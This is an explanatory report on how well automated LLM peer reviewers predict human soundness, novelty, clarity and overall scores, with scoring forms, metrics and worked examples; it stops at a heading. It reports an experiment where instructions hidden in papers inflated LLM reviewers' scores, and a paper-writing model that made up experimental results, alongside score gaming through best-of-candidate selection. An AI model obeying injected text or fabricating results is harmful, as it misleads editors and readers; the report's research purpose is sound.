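# How accurately automated LLM reviewers predict soundness, novelty, clarity and overall review scores

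## Review criteria and the scores attached to them

An automated LLM reviewer is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read a scientific paper and fill in the same form as a human reviewer. It writes a summary, some praise and some criticism, and gives a few scores. Some of these programs, such as the reviewer in Sakana AI's research system, the AI Scientist, use a general model that follows instructions. Others, such as DeepReviewer, use models trained further on past papers and their human reviews. It is hard to judge how closely their scores match those of human reviewers without knowing what the human scores mean.

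Most of the research concerns machine learning conferences. In computer science, a conference paper is often the final publication, with the standing of a journal article in other fields. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest, received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,552 of them, about 27%. Its 17,886 reviewers worked under 1,728 area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers.

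### What a review contains

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tells its reviewers to read the paper and then answer four questions for themselves: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and how significant the work is. Reviewers then write a review with a summary the authors should be able to agree with, the paper's strong and weak points, and questions for the authors.

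Reviewers give a *criterion score*, usually from 1 to 4, to each of three or four aspects of the paper, such as soundness. They also give an *overall score*, on its own scale, which expresses their recommendation to accept or reject, and a *confidence score*, which describes the reviewer rather than the paper. At ICML in 2026, confidence ran from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolute certainty), and a score of 3 or less meant that the reviewer had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Kim and colleagues report an average confidence of about 3.6, so a fair number of soundness scores must come from reviewers who had not checked the proofs carefully.

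Authors then reply and reviewers discuss the paper, after which reviewers at ICLR may change their scores. The area chair writes a meta-review, which summarizes the reviews, and recommends a decision. At ICLR, senior area chairs calibrate decisions across area chairs and help settle borderline papers.

None of the forms discussed here gives a formula for turning criterion scores into an overall score. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) estimated one from ICLR 2026 review data, assuming only that a higher criterion score never lowers the overall score. Contribution was by far the strongest predictor of the overall score, though soundness and presentation mattered too. Individual reviewers departed from the common pattern, so two people who agree on every criterion can still give different recommendations, and a program that predicts every criterion score correctly can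 still get the overall score wrong. Under a simplified model of the decision process, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer weighed the criteria as the community does.

### Why ICLR became the test data

Testing an automated reviewer requires papers with known human scores, including bad papers, which are the hardest to get. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors opt in. ICLR reviews papers publicly on the website OpenReview and afterwards adds the authors' names to every paper, whatever the outcome.

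In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) collected 17,309 rejected papers from ICLR up to 2025, but only 920 from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) for 2021 to 2025. Rejections make up about 5% of the public NeurIPS record, so a program that accepted every paper in a random sample from it would be right about 95% of the time.

*DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses records from ICLR 2024 and 2025 that include the review texts, the exchange with the authors, the criterion and overall scores, the meta-review and the decision. It trains DeepReviewer on 13,378 such records and tests it on 1,286 others.

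Public data has three drawbacks. The version of a paper on OpenReview may include revisions that the reviewers never saw, as Żurawicki and colleagues acknowledge. A model's training data may also have included the paper and its decision. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers, and the model recognised 28 of them. Finally, reviewers may have used LLMs themselves. In a survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of the responding reviewers under a ban on LLMs reported using one anyway. This may have little effect on the scores. In a randomised experiment that Kim and colleagues ran at ICML 2026, reviewers under the ban and reviewers allowed limited help gave nearly identical average scores, 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. But the experiment compared policies rather than actual LLM use, and some reviewers under each policy broke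 the rules.

### The criteria in the words of the forms

For *soundness*, reviewers at ICLR 2025 rated "the soundness of the technical claims, experimental and research methodology" and whether the evidence supported the central claims. ICML's 2026 wording is almost the same, and its guidance tells reviewers to look for correct proofs, reasonable assumptions, well-designed experiments, and honesty about weaknesses. ICML also tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, so modest and exciting papers should meet the same standard of rigour. In 2025, ICML instead asked reviewers to answer questions about soundness in writing, such as which claims lacked support and which proofs they had checked. Written answers may well be more useful to authors, but they give no score for an automated reviewer to predict.

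At both ICLR 2025 and ICML 2026, the *presentation* score covered "writing style and clarity, as well as contextualization relative to prior work". A well-written paper that doesn't discuss prior work can therefore lose points, so the score also reflects a little of the reviewer's judgement about novelty.

*Contribution*, the third ICLR criterion, covers both whether the questions are important and whether the paper brings "a significant originality of ideas and/or execution". In 2025, NeurIPS split these into significance and originality, and used the names quality and clarity for what ICLR calls soundness and presentation.

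| Form | Criteria | Criterion scale | Overall score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 and 2025 | soundness, presentation, contribution | 1–4 | 1 to 10 (in 2025 only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10) | 1–5 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | quality, clarity, significance, originality | 1–4 | 1–6 | 1–5 |
| ICLR 2026 | soundness, presentation, contribution | 1–4 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1–5 |
| ICML 2026 | soundness, presentation, significance, originality | 1–4 | 1–6 | 1–5 |
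| ICLR 2027 | soundness, presentation, informativeness | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–4 |

### Why contribution is not originality

ICML's definitions show that the two parts of contribution, significance and originality, can differ widely. Significance depends on whether the problem matters and whether others are likely to use or build on the work. Originality depends on new insights, tasks, methods or combinations of methods. A paper can score well on originality without a new method, because ICML gives equal credit for new insight from evaluating existing ones.

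An ICML reviewer could score a clever technique for a rare problem 4 for originality and 1 for significance. A routine fix to software that thousands of researchers depend on might get 1 for originality and 4 for significance. On the ICLR form, both papers could get a 2 or a 3 for contribution, because the form has no rule for combining originality and significance. Someone who tests a model on ICLR contribution scores and reports its accuracy on "novelty" has therefore measured how well it predicts a mixture of the two, which each reviewer weighted privately.

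ICLR changed the criterion again for 2027. On the form that Guo reproduces, *informativeness* runs from 1 (the reviewer learned little or nothing new) to 3 (the reviewer learned a lot). The score depends on what the reviewer already knew, so a newcomer and a specialist can honestly rate the same paper differently.

### What a change of scale does

ICLR has a different overall score scale for each year from 2025 to 2027. The 2025 scale included 3 (reject), 5 (marginally below the acceptance threshold), 6 (marginally above it) and 8 (accept), so the step across the threshold was one point, smaller than the two-point step from 6 to 8. In 2026 the ratings became evenly spaced. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) reproduces that year's scale in its prompts, with 6, 8 and 10 as the positive ratings and no 5. The 2027 scale has four ratings: clear rejection, weak rejection, weak acceptance and clear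 acceptance.

A score of 6 meant a marginal accept at ICLR 2025 and a strong accept at ICML 2026, and it cannot be given at ICLR 2027, where the scale stops at 4. An average error of one point is a ninth of the range on a scale from 1 to 10 but a third on a scale from 1 to 4. Rescaling does not make the scores comparable. If the four 2027 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 10, weak reject falls on 4 and weak accept on 7, but the closest labels in 2025 were at 5 and 6.

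Criterion scores have the same problem, though less visibly. The top soundness score meant "excellent" in 2025, but for 2027 it means the reviewer has no significant concerns, which is a lower bar. The bottom score changed from "poor" to significant concerns that do not look easy to address, so reviewers now have to judge whether a flaw can be fixed as well as how bad it is.

Żurawicki and colleagues point out that earlier studies often assumed a fixed scale from 1 to 10. They calculated agreement separately for each year and then averaged the results. Comparisons between years are safer when they use the order of the papers, which a new scale need not change. However, a scale with few steps produces many ties. Guo found that 57.5% of the 125,031 initial ratings at ICLR 2027 were a 2.

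### One paper and three reviewers

Suppose a paper proposes to train language models with less compute by skipping examples they have already learned. The paper contains a proof and experiments on three datasets, and it is clearly written. Three reviewers fill in the ICLR 2025 review form for it.

| | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Overall | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
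| Reviewer B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Reviewer C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.67 | |

Suppose three reviewers agree about everything in a paper except its contribution. Reviewer A works in a neighbouring field and sees an expensive problem with a neat solution. Reviewer B has published on the subject and knows two earlier papers with nearly the same idea. Reviewer C thinks the paper is useful but unsurprising. On the ICML form, A and B might both give a 4 for significance and differ only on originality. On the ICLR 2027 form, B would probably give a 1 for informativeness because B learned nothing from the paper.

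The authors reply that one of the earlier methods works only on images. Reviewer B accepts the point and raises the overall score from 3 to 5, but leaves the contribution score at 2. The mean overall score rises to 6.33, and the area chair recommends acceptance.

One possible target for an automated reviewer is the score of a single human reviewer. Żurawicki and colleagues come close to this when they add the model to the human panel as a member and check whether the panel's agreement rises or falls. But reviewer A's 4 and reviewer B's 2 for contribution are both real human scores, and the model cannot tell from the paper which of the two reviewers the conference will assign.

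The *mean score* is a steadier target than one reviewer's score because averaging cancels out some of the reviewers' personal taste. However, it can be a number that no reviewer chose, such as 5.67, and it does not show how much they disagreed. Three reviewers who all gave contribution a 3 would produce the same mean as A, B and C. The mean also depends on when the scores are recorded, and here it was 5.67 before the discussion and 6.33 after it.

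Authors care most about *the decision*, which also depends on things outside the paper, such as the authors' reply, the area chair's view of any dispute and the strength of the other submissions. Zhu and colleagues test DeepReviewer on decisions as well as ratings. Guo compares models with human scores and has registered further tests against the ICLR 2027 decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

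How accurate a program looks depends on the target it is measured against. If it gives the invented paper an overall score of 6 and recommends acceptance, it is off from the three initial reviews by 2, 3 and 0 points, or 1.67 on average. It is off from their mean by only 0.33, and its recommendation matches the decision. A program can therefore have a low error against the mean and still miss most of what the individual reviewers thought. Reviewers on real panels also disagree a good deal.

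## How automated reviewers produce criterion scores

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and adds one of the likely ones. It produces a soundness score of 3 the same way, without a separate calculation, because 3 is a likely continuation of the instructions, the paper and the unfinished review.

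In a *prompted reviewer*, such as the AI Scientist's, that likelihood depends on the wording of the instructions and on what the model learned about reviewing in its general training. In a *fine-tuned reviewer*, such as DeepReviewer, it also depends on further training on human reviews.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners, generates machine learning ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Its developers wanted a cheap way to grade those papers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated reviewer that costs $0.25 to $0.50 per review.

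The program extracts the raw text of the PDF and sends it to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, along with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and one example review. GPT-4o never sees the figures or page layout, so it can base its presentation score only on the text. The prompt also includes an instruction to be cautious, and to give bad scores and reject if the paper is bad or the model is unsure.

The model writes some thoughts and then fills in a form with labelled fields that other software can read. The sample review in Lu and colleagues' paper begins with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, followed by scores for originality, quality, clarity and significance. It then gives questions and limitations, scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and finally the overall score, the confidence score and the decision. The first four scored criteria overlap heavily with the next three.

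The model then rereads its review and may revise it, for up to five rounds. Lu and colleagues collect five reviews of each paper this way. Finally, the model receives all five, with instructions to act as an area chair, and merges them into a meta-review in the same format. The five reviews come from the same model and prompt, and differ only through random sampling of tokens. Any blind spot of the model is therefore likely to appear in all five, whereas a human panel might include both a specialist and a newcomer.

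The sample review shows that the scores may not reflect a paper's errors. The AI Scientist had written a paper on a diffusion model, a kind of AI that generates data by removing noise step by step. Its new design had two branches, one for global structure and one for local detail. Lu and colleagues found that a layer meant to enlarge the input to the local branch didn't do so, because the code used only two of the layer's four outputs. The paper also described a result that was 3.3% worse as an improvement. The automated reviewer gave the paper 3 out of 4 for soundness and 5 out of 10 overall, and rejected it. It asked for more detail about the faulty layer but didn't mention the misreported result. It had no access to the code, so it could hardly have found the first error, but the second was in the text. It also called an "autoencoder aggregator" unclear, though none appears in the code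 changes that Lu and colleagues print.

### The version in Nature

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) presents a newer and simpler version of the reviewer. It runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at some length before answering.

| | 2024 version | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
| Instruction when unsure | reject | none |
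| Rounds of self-revision | up to 5 | none |
| Example reviews in the prompt | 1 | none |
| Reviews per paper | 5, then a meta-review | 5, then a meta-review |
| Test papers | 500 from ICLR 2022 | 1,000 from ICLR 2017 to 2024, and others from 2025 |
| Balanced accuracy of decisions | 65% | 69% and 66% |

According to the supplement to the *Nature* article, example reviews, rounds of revision and showing the model the figures were dropped because they made little difference to how often its decisions matched the conference's. Only combining five reviews improved all the measures. It raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 77% in these smaller trials, but the margins of error were about ten percentage points either way, so the gain is uncertain.

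Changing the prompt's wording had a much larger effect. With the standard prompt, the model accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 15% of those that ICLR had accepted. When the developers encouraged it to accept papers when in doubt, it accepted 88% of the papers ICLR had rejected. When they encouraged it to reject papers when in doubt, it accepted only 18% of those papers but rejected 41% of the ones ICLR had accepted. Balanced accuracy with this stricter prompt was 73%, practically the same as before, so the added sentence made the model stricter without changing how well it told good papers from bad ones.

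Lu and colleagues submitted three AI-written papers to an ICLR workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference. With its usual prompt, the automated reviewer scored all three papers below the acceptance threshold. After they rewrote the prompt for a workshop, one paper passed, the same one that human reviewers had scored high enough for acceptance.

The reviewer doesn't search the literature, so its scores for originality and contribution depend on what the model learned about earlier work during training. That can't include anything published after the training data ends.

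### Decisions tested, criterion scores untested

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of accepted papers that the program accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A program that rejects everything gets 50%. On papers from 2017 to 2024, the *Nature* version accepted 83% of the accepted papers and rejected 55% of the rejected ones, which gives 69%. On papers from 2025, which are too recent to be in o4-mini's training data, it got 66%, so memory of old decisions can explain only a small part of its success.

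The human figure, also 66%, comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same papers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the papers and conference were different. The automated reviewer is about as accurate as a committee on this measure, but it is much more lenient, so its errors run in the opposite direction. The second NeurIPS committee accepted only 48% of the papers the first had accepted and rejected 83% of those the first had rejected.

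None of this tests the scores for soundness, presentation or contribution. The supplement reports six measures of agreement with human decisions, but none for any criterion. One of the six, the *area under the curve* (AUC), normally measures how well a score ranks papers. But the published AUC values match, to within rounding, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected. The AUC equals that average when it is calculated from yes-or-no decisions alone, so it probably adds no information about the scores.

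The 2024 article includes one check of the overall score. On the 500 ICLR papers, the program's score had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while the scores of two human reviewers had a correlation of 0.14 with each other. Both correlations are low, and the comparison slightly favors the program because an average score is less noisy than a single reviewer's score.

Sakana AI wrote in its announcement of the *Nature* article that the results suggest the program is as reliable as human reviewers "at providing review scores". The published tests support this only for decisions. Evidence on the criterion scores comes from other groups, who have run the same prompts and compared the output with human scores.

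### CycleReviewer

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a reviewer model, CycleReviewer, as part of a training loop. CycleReviewer scores papers written by a second model, also called CycleResearcher, which learns to write more like the highest-scoring ones.

The training data comes from 4,991 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, with more than 16,000 reviews. Weng and colleagues set 782 papers aside for testing. For each of the others, the model gets the full paper, followed by the real reviews with their strengths, weaknesses and scores. It predicts the reviews token by token, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the correct token more likely next time. In standard fine-tuning the penalty for each token is

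−log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If a human reviewer gave a 2 for soundness and the model thought a 2 only 10% likely, the penalty is 2.3. If it thought a 2 was 50% likely, the penalty is 0.7. This treats the scores as separate symbols rather than as points on a scale. When the correct score is a 4, a model that was sure of a 3 pays no less than one that was equally sure of a 1.

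Weng and colleagues trained Mistral-Large-2, a model with 123 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). They added a small set of parameters and trained those in 12 passes over the data.

CycleReviewer generates a panel of reviews for each paper in a single pass, ordered from harshest to most favourable. Each simulated reviewer scores soundness, presentation, contribution and the paper overall. A simulated senior reviewer then recommends a decision, and the program averages the overall scores. On the test papers, this average differed from the human scores by 0.92 points on a ten-point scale, while a single human reviewer differed from the average of the other reviewers by 1.16. CycleReviewer's error was therefore about 21% lower, rather than the 26.89% that Weng and colleagues report. The comparison is also between a simulated panel's average and a single person's score, which gives CycleReviewer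 an advantage because averages avoid extreme scores.

Weng and colleagues chose the fixed order because it guarantees a range of opinions. On accepted papers from several conferences, the lowest overall score in the simulated panel averaged 3.91 and the highest 6.98, while the lowest and highest soundness scores averaged 2.03 and 3.21. But the model has learned to produce a harsh review and a lenient one for every paper, whether or not real reviewers would have disagreed about it. It also writes the later reviews as a continuation of the harsher ones, so they are less independent than the AI Scientist's five reviews.

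CycleReviewer's soundness scores are limited because a reviewer who has only the text can check whether a paper's results fit its claims, but not whether anyone obtained them. CycleResearcher, the model that writes papers in the training loop, does not run experiments. To save time, Weng and colleagues had it make up the results. CycleReviewer gave papers from the smallest version of CycleResearcher an average soundness score of 2.71, compared with 2.70 for 955 human-written preprints. Three human experts gave ten of the papers with made-up results a similar average of 2.6.

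The experts gave those ten papers an average overall score of 4.8, much lower than CycleReviewer's. Weng and colleagues had chosen the papers by generating many candidates and keeping the ones that CycleReviewer scored highest. With 100 candidates to choose from, the average overall score from CycleReviewer rose from 5.36 to 7.02. Picking papers by an automated score favours those that the program overrates, so its accuracy on ordinary submissions doesn't carry over to papers that someone has selected or rewritten to raise that score.

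### DeepReviewer

A published review contains arguments and scores, but little of the reading and checking behind them. Zhu and colleagues wanted DeepReviewer to learn those steps too, so they had other language models write them. Each training sample combines a real paper and its human scores with three stages of machine-written reasoning.

The first stage is a *novelty check*. One model writes three research questions about the paper, another turns them into search terms, and a search of Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, returns about 60 results. A ranking model picks the ten most relevant, and another model writes a report on how the paper compares with them.

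In the next step, the *multi-reviewer assessment*, a model uses each human review and the authors' reply to rewrite the criticism as specific technical advice. For example, if a reviewer complained about a missing comparison and the authors responded by running it, the rewritten review could recommend that experiment.

In the *reliability check*, a model searches the paper for evidence for each comment and assigns a confidence level. Another model then writes a new meta-review from the original one, the reviewers' comments and the results of the check.

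Zhu and colleagues write the process as a chain of probabilities. With *q* for the paper, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ for the three stages, and *a* for the scores,

*p*(*a* | *q*) ∝ ∫ *p*(*a* | *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃, *q*) · *p*(*z*₁ | *q*) · *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁, *q*) · *p*(*z*₃ | *z*₁, *z*₂, *q*) d*z*.

The scores depend on the paper and on all three stages, and each stage depends on the ones before it. The integral averages over every line of reasoning the model might have written. A single run follows only one, so a second run on the same paper can produce different scores.

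A weakness of this reasoning is that the models that wrote it already had the human reviews and the authors' replies, and the novelty report drew on works that the reviewers had cited. DeepReviewer has none of this material when it reads a new paper. It has learned to imitate explanations written with access to the verdict, which may not be the same as learning to reach the verdict. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may miss some of the complexity of human reviewing.

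They used these samples to train Microsoft's Phi-4, this time adjusting all 14 billion of the model's parameters. They also cut each sample to three lengths so that the same model can work in three modes.

| Mode | Steps before the scores | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | none | 3,000 tokens |
| Standard | multi-reviewer assessment, reliability check | 8,000 tokens |
| Best | novelty check with literature search, multi-reviewer assessment, reliability check | 14,500 tokens |

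Only the Best mode looks anything up. In the other two modes, the model scores contribution from memory, as the AI Scientist's reviewer does.

The extra steps improve DeepReviewer's ranking of papers only slightly. Best mode produces almost five times as much text as Fast mode, but the rank correlation between DeepReviewer's overall scores and the human ones rose from 0.326 in Fast mode to 0.355 in Best mode. A rank correlation is 1 if both sets of scores put the papers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Most of DeepReviewer's ability to rank papers seems not to depend on the written reasoning.

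In Standard mode, the user can also choose how many reviewers to simulate, from one to six. Simulating more reviewers generally brought the scores closer to human scores, though the results were uneven for numbers other than four. Zhu and colleagues suggest the unevenness arose because most of the training papers had about four reviewers.

### What fine-tuning adds to a prompt

A review form defines a soundness score of 3 in a word or short phrase but doesn't show how often reviewers give that score. Human reviewers learn this from the reviews they receive and from the other reviews of papers they are assigned. A fine-tuned model learns it from its training data, while a prompted model mostly has to guess how often reviewers give each score.

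Suppose that for papers of a certain kind, three out of four human reviewers give a 3 for soundness and the fourth gives a 2. Under the penalty formula, the average penalty is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 75% to a 3 and 25% to a 2. Training therefore pushes the model towards the distribution of human scores. This happens even if the model cannot assess the papers at all, because it can still learn which scores are common.

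The final scores may vary less than the learned probabilities imply, because developers can set a *temperature*, which controls how strongly the model favors likely tokens. Zhu and colleagues used 0.4 in their tests. At that setting, the model raises each probability to the power of 1/0.4 and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the 3 then comes up about 94% of the time and the 2 about 6%. Low temperatures make scores more repeatable, but make the less common scores rarer than they are among humans.

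The average scores fit this account. Human overall scores average 5.18 in DeepReviewer's training data and 5.33 for the test papers. DeepReviewer's own scores averaged 5.38 in one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. With the AI Scientist's prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 4.23 and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 6.76, a gap of about two and a half points between models given the same form and guidelines.

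Fine-tuning seems to reduce the error in scores more than it improves the ranking of papers. On contribution scores at ICLR 2024, DeepSeek-R1 with the AI Scientist's prompt ranked papers almost as well as the fine-tuned DeepReviewer (rank correlations of 0.30 and 0.33), but its average error was 1.30 points, compared with 0.37 for DeepReviewer.

Prompted models can also be corrected with less effort, for example by setting a score threshold for acceptance. In 2024, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, left to make its own decisions, rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. When they instead accepted every paper with an overall score of at least 6, the figure fell to 39%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored papers so generously that they had to set the threshold at 8. A threshold corrects the decisions but not the scores, so an author who gets a soundness score of 3 from one of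 these models still can't tell whether that is a good score for that model.

Knowledge from fine-tuning also goes out of date. CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer learned the habits of ICLR reviewers in 2024 and 2025, and ICLR has since changed its overall scoring scale and its criteria.

### Several scores from one text

In all of these systems, the model writes the criterion scores as part of a longer text. Before scoring contribution, it has already described the paper's strengths and weaknesses and has usually scored soundness and presentation, all of which affects the contribution score it is likely to give. A harsh remark about weak experiments could lower that score even if the idea is new. Psychologists call this kind of spillover in people the halo effect. It can also affect the overall score, which is usually another field on the form, although an automated reviewer developed at Stanford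 calculates the overall score from the criterion scores using a regression.

Some design choices make spillover more likely. When the 2024 version of the AI Scientist's reviewer revises a review, it is instructed to keep to the spirit of the original unless there are glaring issues, so a poor initial assessment can easily persist through all five rounds. Zhu and colleagues had a model remove DeepReviewer training samples in which the reasoning contradicted the scores. Human reviewers sometimes praise a paper warmly and then give it a low score, but DeepReviewer will have been trained on few such cases and has learned to keep its scores consistent with what it has just written.

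The best evidence that other text can shift a criterion score comes from an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into papers and compared the scores with and without them. Gemini's average overall score rose from 4.23 to 8.49, and its soundness score rose by 1.38 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's soundness score rose by 1.10. DeepReviewer's overall score rose by 0.31 and its soundness score by 0.12. The research in the papers was unchanged, so the instructions must have caused the increases. However, the instructions were in the paper, not in the review, and the experiment doesn't show how much one criterion score affects the next.

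It's also possible that the order of the form matters little. A model may arrive at a general impression while it reads the paper, and all its scores may then reflect that impression. This fits the results from DeepReviewer's Fast and Best modes, where thousands of tokens of analysis hardly changed how well it ranked papers. A model like o4-mini may also settle on its scores while reasoning, before it starts on the form.

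A simple, direct test would be to ask for the criterion scores in a different order, or for each one in a separate run without the others in view, and see whether the scores change. The developers of these three systems report no such test. Correlations between the criterion scores can't replace this test, because good papers are often good in several ways at once, and human reviewers have general impressions too.

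## How accuracy is measured and what a constant guess achieves

An automated reviewer can be accurate in two ways. Its scores can be close to the human scores, or they can rank papers in the same order. Most measures capture only one of these, and a reviewer can do well on one and badly on the other.

A *constant guess*, which gives every paper the same typical score without reading it, is a useful baseline for checking any result. If most papers get a 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, always answering 3 comes close to the human scores, even though it can't distinguish better papers from worse ones.

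### Four measures

Let *h*ᵢ be the human score of paper *i*, *m*ᵢ the program's score and *n* the number of papers. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between the two, in points of the scale:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|.

The *mean squared error* (MSE) squares each distance before averaging:

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)².

An error of two points adds as much to the MAE as two errors of one point, but twice as much to the MSE. Researchers often report the square root of the MSE (RMSE), which is in points again. The constant guess with the lowest MAE is the median human score, and the one with the lowest MSE is the mean. The MSE also splits neatly into two parts:

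MSE = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

The first part comes from scoring too high or too low overall. The second comes from errors that differ from paper to paper.

*Spearman's rank correlation* uses only the order of the papers. Each score is replaced by its rank, and tied papers share the average of their ranks. With *R*ᵢ for the human ranks, *S*ᵢ for the program's ranks, and *R̄* and *S̄* for their averages,

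ρ = Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √[Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² · Σ (*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)²].

*Pairwise accuracy* also concerns order and is easier to interpret. Take all *P* pairs of papers with different human scores. If the program gives the better paper the higher score in *C* of them and ties the two papers in *T* of them, then

*A* = (*C* + *T*/2) / *P*.

Random scoring gets about 50%. Adding one point to every score a program gives changes its MAE and MSE but not its ρ or *A*.

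### Ten papers and four programs

Suppose ten papers have human soundness scores of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and four programs score them.

| Program | Its scores, in the same order | MAE | MSE | ρ | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 3 for every paper | 0.4 | 0.4 | undefined | 50% |
| One point too low | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 100% |
| Partly right | 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 73% |
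| Blind to the best papers | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 50% |

The constant guess is off by one point on four papers, which gives an MAE of 0.4. It ties all 28 pairs of papers whose human scores differ, and its rank correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

The program that is always one point too low has the worst MAE in the table, but it ranks the papers in the same order as the human scores. Adding one point to each of its scores would give the human scores exactly. No such correction would work for the constant guess, because it gives every paper the same score.

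The third program recognises one of the two weak papers and one of the two strong ones, but misjudges two ordinary papers. Its MAE and MSE equal those of the constant guess, although an editor would learn something from its scores. The fourth gives the two best papers a 2, and only the MSE reflects how bad those errors are.

Even a program with real judgement has trouble beating a constant guess on distance. If σ is the standard deviation of the human scores, a constant guess at their mean has an RMSE of σ. A program whose scores have an ordinary (Pearson) correlation *r* with the human ones can get down to

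RMSE = σ √(1 − *r*²),

and only if someone first rescales its scores in the best possible way. With *r* = 0.4, slightly above DeepReviewer's rank correlation for overall scores, the error falls by about 8%.

### What a stricter prompt changes

In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers under ten prompts. When the model was given only the paper and the review form, its overall scores averaged 1.46 points above the human scores, and the MAE was 1.58. A longer prompt added reviewer guidelines and an area chair's advice to be selective, including choosing the lower rating when undecided. With that prompt, the average gap fell to 0.20 points and the MAE to 0.94.

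The rank correlation barely changed, from 0.377 to 0.387, as did the standard deviation of the errors, from 1.157 to 1.153. By the formula above, the MSE fell from about 3.5 to 1.4, almost entirely because the average error shrank. A stricter prompt had much the same effect on The AI Scientist's reviewer.

Which prompt looks best also depends on the measure. The area chair prompt had the lowest MAE of the ten, but a plainer one had the highest rank correlation (0.423) with an MAE of 1.46. Another prompt described past scoring patterns and included an instruction to lower the first rating, usually by about a point. Its average rating came closest to the human average, within 0.05 points, but it had the lowest rank correlation (0.321).

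A constant guess on these papers would have an MAE of roughly 1.0. This estimate comes from a small model that Qin and colleagues trained to predict the human ratings, which had an MAE of 0.79. Its squared error was 63% of what a constant guess at the mean would have, so its RMSE was about 79% of the constant guess's. The estimate assumes that its MAE was also about 79% of the constant guess's. With its best prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 would then be only slightly closer to the human scores than a constant guess, and with the basic prompt it would be much further away.

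### PeerRead and the importance of variance

Researchers used a constant baseline for criterion scores well before chatbots. In *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to predict scores from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including soundness, originality, clarity and impact. Their baseline always predicted the criterion's average score in the training data.

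For 137 papers at the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the reviewers gave the scores themselves. For ICLR 2017, two of the researchers inferred the scores from the text of 1,304 reviews. The networks read the beginning of the paper, the beginning of a human review, or both.

Kang and colleagues focused on the two criteria whose scores varied most at each conference. At ACL these were originality and clarity, and at ICLR they were appropriateness (whether the paper suits the conference) and comparison with earlier work. Networks that read both the paper and the review beat the baseline on all four, and networks that read only the review beat it on three. Across all criteria, the average gain was slight. The abstract instead gives originality and impact as examples of high-variance criteria on which the networks beat the baseline, but impact scores at ACL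 varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The error of a constant guess depends on how much the scores vary. ACL appropriateness scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, so always guessing the mean gave an RMSE of about 0.4 points, and a program whose predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with the actual scores could reduce that by only about 0.03. At ICLR, the standard deviation for appropriateness was 1.3, and a program with the same correlation could reduce the RMSE by about 0.11. A criterion on which nearly everyone gives the same score will therefore look easy to predict, even if no program can tell which papers are the exceptions.

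High variance can itself be an artifact of the data. Only about 5% of the ICLR reviews discussed appropriateness, probably because reviewers rarely mention it unless the paper seems out of place. That leaves about 65 scores, of which perhaps three were in the test set, since it contained 5% of the papers. The ACL test set would have had about seven papers. The winning networks also received a human review as input, so their success shows mainly that scores can be predicted from a reviewer's wording.

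### Identical errors in MMReview

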